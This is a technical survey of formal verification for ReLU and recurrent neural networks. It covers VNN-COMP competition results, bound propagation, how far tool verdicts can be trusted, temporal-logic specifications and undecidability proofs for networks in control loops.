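The main track had 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and does not appear in the list of incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

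| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| SAT ReLU (3SAT formulas as networks) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
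| Vision transformers (small images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

The lattice benchmark is the closest to the ReTL experiments. Its networks have two inputs and one output, and each specification compares the output with a random number for inputs in the square [−2, 2]². The paper's interval formula has the same form. INT 1 has 27 parameters, while the smallest lattice network has about 17,000, many of them zero. Five tools solved all 32 instances.

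ACAS Xu has long been a standard test for neural network verifiers. Its 45 networks have 300 hidden neurons each and advise pilots on turns to avoid other aircraft. When the networks' creators first checked their properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 test instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer, through essentially the reduction used to prove that checking is NP-hard. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four tools answered all 100 instances correctly. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case as formulas grow, because random formulas of this size are not the worst case.

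The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their instances. One reason is that transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLU. Another is that the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. Some of the VGGNet16 specifications, by contrast, allow only a single pixel to change.

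Proofs can be slow even for plain image classifiers. Another benchmark uses six convolutional networks that were trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 robustness tasks on these networks unsolved after 1,000 seconds. The competition used 60 of the tasks, deliberately including many slow ones, and the best tool solved 38.

### Bounds instead of patterns

The best tools start by calculating bounds that hold for all activation patterns together, rather than by listing the patterns. They split the problem only when the bounds are too loose. The ReTL interval formula on INT 1 illustrates this approach.

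Over the unit square, neurons 1 and 2 are off. The sum of neuron 3 lies between 4 and 16, that of neuron 4 between −1 and 7, and that of neuron 5 between −5 and 10. The hidden values therefore satisfy h₃ ≥ 4, h₄ ≤ 7 and h₅ ≥ 0, and

y₁ = −8h₃ + 4h₄ − 8h₅ − 10 ≤ −32 + 28 − 0 − 10 = −14

This proves y₁ < 20 with a few additions, whereas the ReTL algorithm writes out 32 systems. The true maximum is −24, but the calculation gives a bound of −14 because it combines neuron 3's smallest value, at (0, 0), with neuron 4's largest, at (0, 1), as if one input could produce both.

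Linear bounds avoid much of this loss because they remember how each neuron depends on the input. Let z₄ and z₅ be the sums of neurons 4 and 5. For sums between −1 and 7, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (7, 7), so h₄ ≤ 7(z₄ + 1)/8. It also lies above every line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1, so h₅ ≥ αz₅. Neuron 3 is always on and needs no approximation. Substituting all this gives

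y₁ ≤ (−80.5 − 72α)x₁ + (−36.5 + 48α)x₂ − 17.5 − 8α

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most −17.5 on the square. The best slope is α = 73/96, which lowers the bound to about −23.58. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to optimising such slopes, which the tool does for all neurons by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

A verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases on an uncertain neuron, a method called branch and bound. If neuron 4 is off, y₁ is at most −42. If it is on, h₄ equals z₄, and α = 3/4 gives a bound of exactly −24, so no further splits are needed here. The β in the tool's name stands for the technique that uses each case's conditions when computing the bounds.

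SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551 of the competition's instances (46%) without branching. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tries linear bounds.

Another approach computes the exact set of outputs. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, represent sets of values as "stars", each an affine image of a polyhedron. At every ReLU, the algorithm splits a star into a part where the sum is negative and a part where it isn't, and discards any empty part. On INT 1 and the unit square, it would end with three stars, one for each pattern that occurs. The number of stars can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

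Their version also accepts unbounded input sets. The ReTL tie formula has one, since it puts only an upper limit on x[1] and no limit on x[2]. The upper line for neuron 4 in the calculation above needed both a lower and an upper limit on the sum, so methods that rely on such lines have to treat unbounded inputs separately, while the exact method works as before.

### How far to trust a verdict

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof is harder, and most tools return only "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists. The organisers usually don't know the right answer. They treat an "unsat" result as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false one can go unnoticed.

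There are reasons to doubt some of the reported proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its author acknowledges that its "unsat" answers are not sound. It still received full marks on the lattice benchmark, including for 20 supposed proofs. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's answers may be correct, but this benchmark can expose few false proofs because its creators had removed most instances with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

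Two benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. The correct answers in SAT ReLU are known in advance, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track was on SoundnessBench.

To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's constraints, so a true property could be judged false. For example, class 1 wins on INT 1 at every input whose coordinates lie between −0.0215 and 0.0215. If a checker tolerates an excess of 0.0001, it accepts (0.0216, −0.0216), where class 2 wins, as a counterexample. A proof and a counterexample for the same instance could then both count as correct.

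Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the outputs miss theirs by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. The ReTL prototype's tie on INT 1 would fall into this category.

In the long term, the organisers want to require a checkable proof with every "unsat". For a ReLU network, the proof can consist of multipliers like those in the robustness example, with one set for each case the verifier distinguished.

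### Do current tools accept alternating quantifiers?

The VNN-COMP specifications, like all VNN-LIB queries, are purely existential, so none of them alternates quantifiers. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) defines verification queries for the whole field in essentially the same way.

Tools that translate from richer languages have the same limit. *Vehicle* (2022) describes a compiler that reported an error if a property contained both universal and existential quantifiers. Users may rarely have noticed this limit, because many of the properties they want need only one kind of quantifier, as Bollig observes of the specifications in his notes.

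The range of existential queries that verifiers can check has grown. The 2026 competition included benchmarks available only in Roy and colleagues' new version of VNN-LIB. Two of them use variants of ACAS Xu. Judging by their names, one compares networks with the same structure and the other concerns monotonicity. The best tools solved all 50 instances of each.

Current verifiers can still check some two-block properties, because they can supply the missing value themselves. One example is the common output bound, ∃c ∀x.(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○²x[1] ≤ c). The calculation above gave y₁ ≤ −14 on the whole square, so c = −14 is a witness. Any tool based on bound propagation routinely computes such a bound, even for networks with millions of parameters. This property, which the ReTL experiment was meant to test, is therefore among the easiest for current tools to check.

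For a formula of the form ∀x ∃x′, a user can try to replace x′ with a rule. Suppose both inputs of INT 1 lie between −0.03 and 0.03, class 2 means that a loan is refused, and applicants may lower x₁ by up to 0.05. The requirement is that every refused applicant can reach class 1. A natural rule is to lower x₁ by the full 0.05, which leaves a universal formula:

∀x.(x is refused → x − (0.05, 0) gets class 1)

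This is true because a refused applicant has x₁ > 0.021, so the new value lies between −0.029 and −0.02, and class 1 wins by at least 3.7. An ordinary verifier can prove this. A counterexample, however, would only have shown that the rule fails for some applicant, who might still succeed with a different change.

General methods don't need such a rule. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes quantifier elimination, which, for example, turns ∃x(y > x²) into y > 0. The approach first establishes properties of a system's components, then uses them to derive properties of the whole system. Because it works in Tarski arithmetic, it covers products of variables, which ReTL formulas don't need.

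Solvers for linear arithmetic are a closer match. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, accepts linear formulas over the real numbers with quantifiers in any order, so it can read a ReTL formula once the network is written out. Surjectivity of INT 1 would be a suitable first test because it is known to be false, with the output (0, 0) as a counterexample. VNN-COMP has no benchmark of this kind, so its results don't show how many neurons such a solver could handle.

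## What changes when the network runs over many time steps?

Every network so far has computed a single output. A controller runs repeatedly. It takes the state of a vehicle as input, outputs an action, and does the same with the new state a moment later. Bollig gives a typical requirement for such systems, which is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls below it again.

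In ReTL, time is the layer index. It ends at the output layer, so a translator can write out every temporal operator in full. In a running system, time counts the steps of the run. INT 1, the running example, has two inputs and two outputs, so we can feed its output back in as the next input. Starting from (0, 0), the states are

(0, 0), (−26, −28), (1384, −824), (−113484, −207728), …

For a run of ten steps, the property "x₂ is never positive" still expands into a conjunction with one inequality per step. Without a limit on the number of steps, the conjunction would be infinitely long. This property has a short proof anyway, because the second output of INT 1 is at most −1 for every input. Many other properties have no such proof, and no algorithm can decide all of them.

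### A logic for sequences of vectors

A recurrent network reads a sequence of vectors and keeps a memory from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues, whose paper is a follow-up to ReTL, consider networks in which every layer computes

hᵢ = ReLU(Wcᵢ + Uhᵢ₋₁ + b)

at step i. The vector cᵢ comes from the layer below, and hᵢ₋₁ is the layer's own previous output, with h₀ = 0. If U is zero in every layer, the network has no memory and treats each vector separately.

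Their logic, LTLf[x], describes finite sequences of vectors. The symbol x stands for the vector at the current step and Xx for the next one. Terms can also contain constants, sums and products with constant matrices. Formulas combine comparisons between terms with the Boolean connectives, X and U, but there are no quantifiers. If the vectors have a single entry and the threshold is 10, a version of Bollig's requirement reads

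G(x ≥ 10 → F(x < 10))

This formula would be pointless in ReTL, where x has the same value at every position. In LTLf[x], each step forward brings in new data, so X(x ≥ 0) and Xx ≥ 0 mean the same thing.

After the end of the sequence, x counts as the zero vector. A sequence of length 3 has positions 0, 1 and 2, so the statement "the first entry of X³x is at most the second" means 0 ≤ 0 and is always true. Liang and colleagues use this statement in their experiments to express that class 2 wins at the last step, and they report cases where it fails. The experiments must therefore number the steps from 1, unlike the formal definition.

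A verification task is a triple (φ{N}ψ)ₖ, where φ is a precondition on the input sequence, ψ is a postcondition on the output sequence, and k is the length of both sequences. In the qualitative version, the triple is true if every input sequence that satisfies φ produces an output sequence that satisfies ψ.

When k is fixed, the temporal operators can still be eliminated by expansion. A sequence of k vectors with n entries each is one vector with kn entries, and k steps of the network form one larger ReLU computation. The triple is then a Π1 statement, and checking it is in coNP if the k steps count towards the size of the problem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that linear constraints could express the same properties, but they prefer temporal logic for the reasons given in the ReTL paper.

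### Pushing polyhedra through the network

Their tool, BPMC2, starts with the set of input sequences that satisfy φ, which is a finite union of polyhedra, and computes the set of outputs layer by layer and step by step. It stores each polyhedron as a list of vertices, plus directions if the polyhedron is unbounded. An affine map only moves the vertices. For ReLU, the tool takes one coordinate at a time, splits the polyhedron where that coordinate is zero, much like the star method in the previous section, and flattens the negative part onto the cut.

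On the square with −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, applying ReLU to x₁ leaves the right half unchanged and flattens the left half into the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).

A cut can create a new vertex for every pair of old vertices on opposite sides. Liang and colleagues estimate that the number of vertices can square at each propagation step. A network with two hidden layers and three input vectors needs nine steps, so ten vertices could become 10⁵¹².

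To prevent this, BPMC2 replaces polyhedra with larger ones that have fewer vertices. If all outputs in the larger set satisfy ψ, so do the real outputs. If some don't, they may be artefacts of the enlargement, so the tool traces them backwards through the network to check whether a permitted input produces them. It keeps only a limited number of sample points at each backward step, so it could miss a real counterexample.

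The quantitative version of the triple measures how much of the output set satisfies ψ. BPMC2 draws random points from a box around the enlarged output set, discards those that no permitted input produces, and counts how many of the rest satisfy ψ. Estimating the true value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 points. The enlargement must not raise the dimension of the set, because if it turned a flat piece into a solid one, a random point would almost never hit the original piece and the estimate would be 0 divided by 0.

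Liang and colleagues call the result the probability that ψ holds when the input satisfies φ. But they define it as a share of output volume, which can be very different from a share of the inputs. In the example with the square, suppose ψ requires x₁ to be positive after the ReLU. Half of the inputs violate ψ, but the ReLU maps that half to a segment with no area. The tool's measure would therefore be 100%, even though the qualitative answer is "false".

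### What BPMC2 checked

The experiments use five networks with random weights. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of output volume.

| Layer widths | Steps | Property | Verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-3-3-2 | 3 | same class if one entry of the third vector rises by up to 0.05 | true | 1.000 |
| 2-3-3-2 | 3 | the same for a rise of up to 0.10 | false | 0.705 |
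| 2-7-10-10-7-3 | 3 | same class if one entry of the first vector rises by up to 0.10 | false | 0.884 |
| 8-6-6-2 | 6 | same class if all entries of the third vector fall by up to 0.10 | true | 1.000 |
| 1-2-2 | 3 | rising inputs lead to class 2 | false | 0.174 |
| 1-2-2 | 3 | if the second input is at most 0, the first output falls at every step | false | 0.694 |
| 1-6-2 | 3 | if the first input is at most the second, class 2 wins | true | 1.000 |

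The last three properties are temporal, and each took less than half a second. The robustness checks took about 1 second on average for the first network in the table and 6 seconds for the largest network in the paper, which has four hidden layers and 34 hidden neurons. On the network with six steps, replacing polyhedra with simpler ones reduced the time from about 14 seconds to just over 1 second and hardly changed memory use.

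The tool also searched for adversarial examples. On the first network, changing a single number in the input sequence from −2.33 to −2.39 changed the predicted class.

### Sequences of any length

Every triple has a length bound. Liang and colleagues leave unbounded inputs to future work, but there is a fundamental obstacle to handling them. Bollig considers recurrent networks that read a string one letter per step and return a number at the end. A program could check whether some string of length 10 gives a result of at least ½ by trying every such string, but if the string can have any length, the question is undecidable.

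The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each letter has two binary words, for example:

| Letter | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| a | 101 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 110 |

The problem is to find a non-empty string whose first words, joined in order, give the same result as its second words. Here ab is a solution, because the first words, 101 and 10, join to give 10110, and so do the second words, 10 and 110. No algorithm can decide for every such table whether a solution exists.

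To use this, a network with a fixed number of neurons has to compare two binary words of any length. It can store each word as a single number p, which starts at 0 and becomes p/2 when the next digit is 0 and (p + 1)/2 when the next digit is 1. The word 10110 gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.8125 and finally 0.40625. Two words that both begin with 1 have the same number only if they are equal.

Reading a letter appends a whole word, which is still an affine update. For the first word of a, 101, the new value is (p + 5)/8. Bollig implements these updates as probabilistic automata, machines that change state at random, with p as the probability of being in an accepting state. If p₁ and p₂ are the numbers for the two joined words, a combined automaton accepts with probability

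(p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2

which is ½ exactly when p₁ = p₂. After a, the two numbers are 5/8 and 1/4 and the result is 11/16. After ab, both are 13/32 and the result is ½.

A recurrent network has the same weights at every step, whereas the automaton needs a different update for each letter. Bollig solves this by assigning each hidden neuron to one letter. The neuron computes

ReLU(q + s − 1)

where q is its new probability and s is 1 if its letter is the current one and 0 otherwise. If the letters match, the result is q. If they don't, q − 1 is at most 0 and ReLU turns it into 0.

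So far, this shows that no algorithm can decide whether the result is ever exactly ½. To extend this to "at least ½", Bollig builds another automaton that accepts with probability r(1 − r), where r is the original result. This product reaches its maximum of ¼ only at r = ½, so it is at least ¼ only when r is exactly ½. The network's output layer can then shift the threshold from ¼ back to ½.

The output neuron in the proof uses a sigmoid, but a linear output compared with 0 would work equally well, because a sigmoid returns at least ½ exactly when its input is at least 0. The proof does require the network to store exact real numbers. If every hidden neuron returned only 0 or 1, n neurons would have at most 2ⁿ memory states, and a program could search them all. A program could also search all the states of a network with floating-point numbers in principle, but there would be far too many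 in practice.

### A network that controls a system

Feed-forward networks have the same problem once they are part of a loop. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), Schilling and Zimmermann study a ReLU network N that controls a "plant" P, such as a vehicle. At every step, the network computes a control input u = N(x) from the state x, and the plant moves to the state P(x, u). They ask whether some initial state in one polyhedron ever leads to a state in another.

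This is undecidable even if the plant just passes u on as the next state, so that the network's output becomes its next input, as with INT 1 above. The proof simulates a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold natural numbers. The last line stops the program, and each earlier line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops.

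The state of the loop consists of the line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁. For each line ℓ, a small part of the network detects whether the program is at that line:

a = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ))

This is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. The instructions are then easy to carry out, and in slightly simplified form they work like this:

- To increase c₀, the network adds a to both c₀ and p.
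- To decrease c₀, it replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a) and adds a to p.
- To jump to line m if c₀ is 0, it computes j = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if the program is at line ℓ and c₀ is 0. It then adds a + (m − ℓ − 1)j to p.

Suppose line 0 increases c₀, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is 0, and line 2 stops the program. If we write each state as (line, c₀, c₁), the program runs through (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2 and never repeats a state. A person can see why this program runs forever, but an algorithm that could tell whether any such program runs forever would solve the halting problem for these machines.

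The construction uses only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, integer weights and one initial state. A single hidden layer is also enough if the network has more inputs and outputs. Seven steps of this shallow network then simulate one step of the deep one. A marker circulates through seven extra entries so that a state counts as a target only at every seventh step.

A program can still confirm that a target is reachable by checking whether it can be reached in 0 steps, then in 1 step, then in 2, and so on. Each check is decidable, because the same kind of automata that Bollig uses for linear arithmetic can describe the states reachable in a fixed number of steps. The program runs forever if the target is unreachable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for every plant that such an automaton can describe, including plants that switch between finitely many affine rules, which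 can model adaptive cruise control. For safety, this means that an algorithm can find every violation given enough time, but no algorithm can confirm every safe system.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Practical tools therefore either limit the number of steps or accept "unknown" as an answer. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti do both in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025). Their systems contain one or more agents, each with its own network, which may have memory. The environment may have several possible next states, and the agents may observe only part of it. Specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic whose basic facts are linear inequalities about the environment's state, and a system satisfies a formula if every possible run does.

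A bounded formula uses only "next" and the Boolean connectives, so it covers a fixed number of steps and is decidable. A solver has to receive the whole formula at once. The paper argues that checking the inequalities one at a time is enough, but this works for "and", not for "or". For example, if x can start anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula x ≤ 0.5 ∨ x ≥ 0.5 is true for every run, but neither inequality is.

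Hosseini and colleagues combine two methods, which they illustrate with a small recurrent network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ take new values between 0 and 1 at every step, and its output z starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

The property is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bound propagation calculates an interval for every value. Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so the method fails to prove the property.

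The other method, mixed-integer linear programming, encodes all three steps exactly with linear constraints and an on/off variable for each ReLU. It shows that z is always 0, because y₁ can never exceed y₂. The bounds still help by showing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU for y₂ needs no on/off variable.

The largest test of this kind uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft in the wind. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the property limits the craft's tilt after t steps. For t = 10, the combined method took between 396 and 553 seconds, depending on the limit. An older method that unrolls the recurrent network into a feed-forward one exceeded the 10,000-second time limit for t = 6 and above.

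The paper also claims a speed-up of around ten times over integer programming alone for larger t, but its table does not support this. When bounds alone settled the question, which happened only for t up to 3, the speed-up was often far more than tenfold. In all other cases, the new method was between 1.3 and 4.1 times as fast as integer programming alone.

Another test has two or four agents that must move to landmarks without colliding. It uses two nested properties:

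- Liveness: at each of the first t steps, the first agent is at a landmark within the next t steps.
- Stability: within t steps, the first agent reaches a landmark and stays at one for t steps.

The tool gave verdicts for t up to 9, and its running time grew almost exponentially with t. According to the paper, only the stability formula was true, but stability implies liveness, so liveness would have to be true too. The labels were probably swapped, because the paper describes the two properties in one order and prints their formulas in the other.

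Linear temporal logic formulas refer to all runs. Branching-time formulas can also express that some run exists, and can combine the two, as in "the environment has a next state from which every continuation is safe for five steps". If the environment chooses from a continuous range, such a formula has two quantifier blocks. If it has finitely many options, a checker can list them with "or" and "and", but three options per step produce 59,049 runs of ten steps. Akintunde and co-authors developed a bounded method of this type for several agents. Hosseini and colleagues note that it requires feed-forward networks, so the agents have no memory.

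Signal temporal logic takes a different route. It attaches a time window to every temporal operator and gives each formula a number as well as a truth value. For the requirement that the speed s is at most 10 at some point within two steps, the number is

max(10 − s₀, 10 − s₁, 10 − s₂)

For the speeds 14, 12 and 9, this is 1, so the requirement holds with 1 to spare. "Or" and "eventually" become a maximum, while "and" and "always" become a minimum. ReLU neurons can compute a maximum, as we saw at the start. They can also compute a minimum, because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

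If the plant is piecewise linear too, the run and the formula together form one ReLU network with a single output. For a formula built from ≤ and ≥ without negation, the property holds for all initial states exactly when this output is never negative. This is an ordinary interval bound, so any verifier from the previous section can try to prove it. The combined network contains one copy of the controller for each step in the window.

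### Runs without an end

For unbounded formulas, the problem that Hosseini and colleagues study is undecidable, as one would expect, since Schilling and Zimmermann's loop is a special case. Their tool searches for evidence that settles the question after finitely many steps. The kind of evidence depends on the formula and on the answer:

| Formula | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that it is false |
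|---|---|---|
| always φ | an invariant within φ | a run that violates φ within k steps |
| eventually φ | every run reaches φ within k steps | a lasso, or an invariant that excludes φ |

An invariant is a set of states that contains all initial states and that no step can leave. In the small recurrent network above, the set of states with z = 0 is an invariant, which proves z ≤ 2 for all time. Finding an invariant is difficult, but checking whether a proposed polyhedron is one takes only a Π1 formula.

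The tool looks for invariants from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and keeps adding successors until no new states appear. The other starts with all conceivable states and applies the system's step until every remaining state satisfies φ. For INT 1 in a loop and the property x₂ ≤ 0, the search from the initial state (0, 0) gets nowhere while the numbers keep growing. The search from all states succeeds after one step, because every output of INT 1 has x₂ ≤ −1. (The printed algorithm never tests φ on the initial states themselves, an omission that is easy to repair.)

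A lasso is a run that goes back to an earlier state and so can repeat the loop forever. If φ fails at every state on the lasso, "eventually φ" is false. The paper defines this correctly, but its algorithm compares sets of states instead of following a single run, and it returns "false" as soon as a state reachable after t steps was also reachable at an earlier step.

Detecting a lasso by checking whether sets of reachable values overlap can give a wrong answer. Let x start between 0 and 1 and grow by 1 at every step, so the property "eventually x ≥ 100" is true. After one step, x lies between 1 and 2. The number 1 is in both the initial set and this one, so the algorithm reports a lasso. But no run returns to 1, which is the initial state of one run and the second state of another. Integer programming can avoid the error by requiring both occurrences to lie on the same run.

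None of these methods can prove certain true properties. Suppose x may start at any value from 0 upwards and falls by 1 at every step. Every run eventually reaches x ≤ 0, but a run from 1,000 needs 1,000 steps and the starting value has no upper limit, so no single k works for every run. No run forms a lasso either, so even a corrected search can only answer "unknown". The printed algorithm would wrongly answer "false", because 1, for example, is both an initial state and the successor of 2.

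In the experiments, the invariant search worked well on Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, the tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the cart stays near the centre and the pole's angle never exceeds a given limit. It did so for all four limits tested, from π/40 to π/10.

For a network with a single layer of 32 neurons, it proved the limit π/40 in 41 seconds but timed out at π/30 and π/10. The timeouts are strange because an angle that never exceeds π/40 never exceeds the larger limits either, so the same invariant would have proved them.

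Properties with "eventually" were harder to check. The test was whether an agent always swings a pendulum upright at some point. With two recurrent layers of 10 neurons, the tool timed out for three of the four definitions of "upright".

These simulations use sines and cosines, which linear constraints cannot express. Hosseini and colleagues replace them with piecewise linear approximations, so their proofs apply to the approximate cart and pendulum. Extending a proof to the original simulation would also require bounding the approximation error at every step, which for an unbounded property means infinitely many steps.
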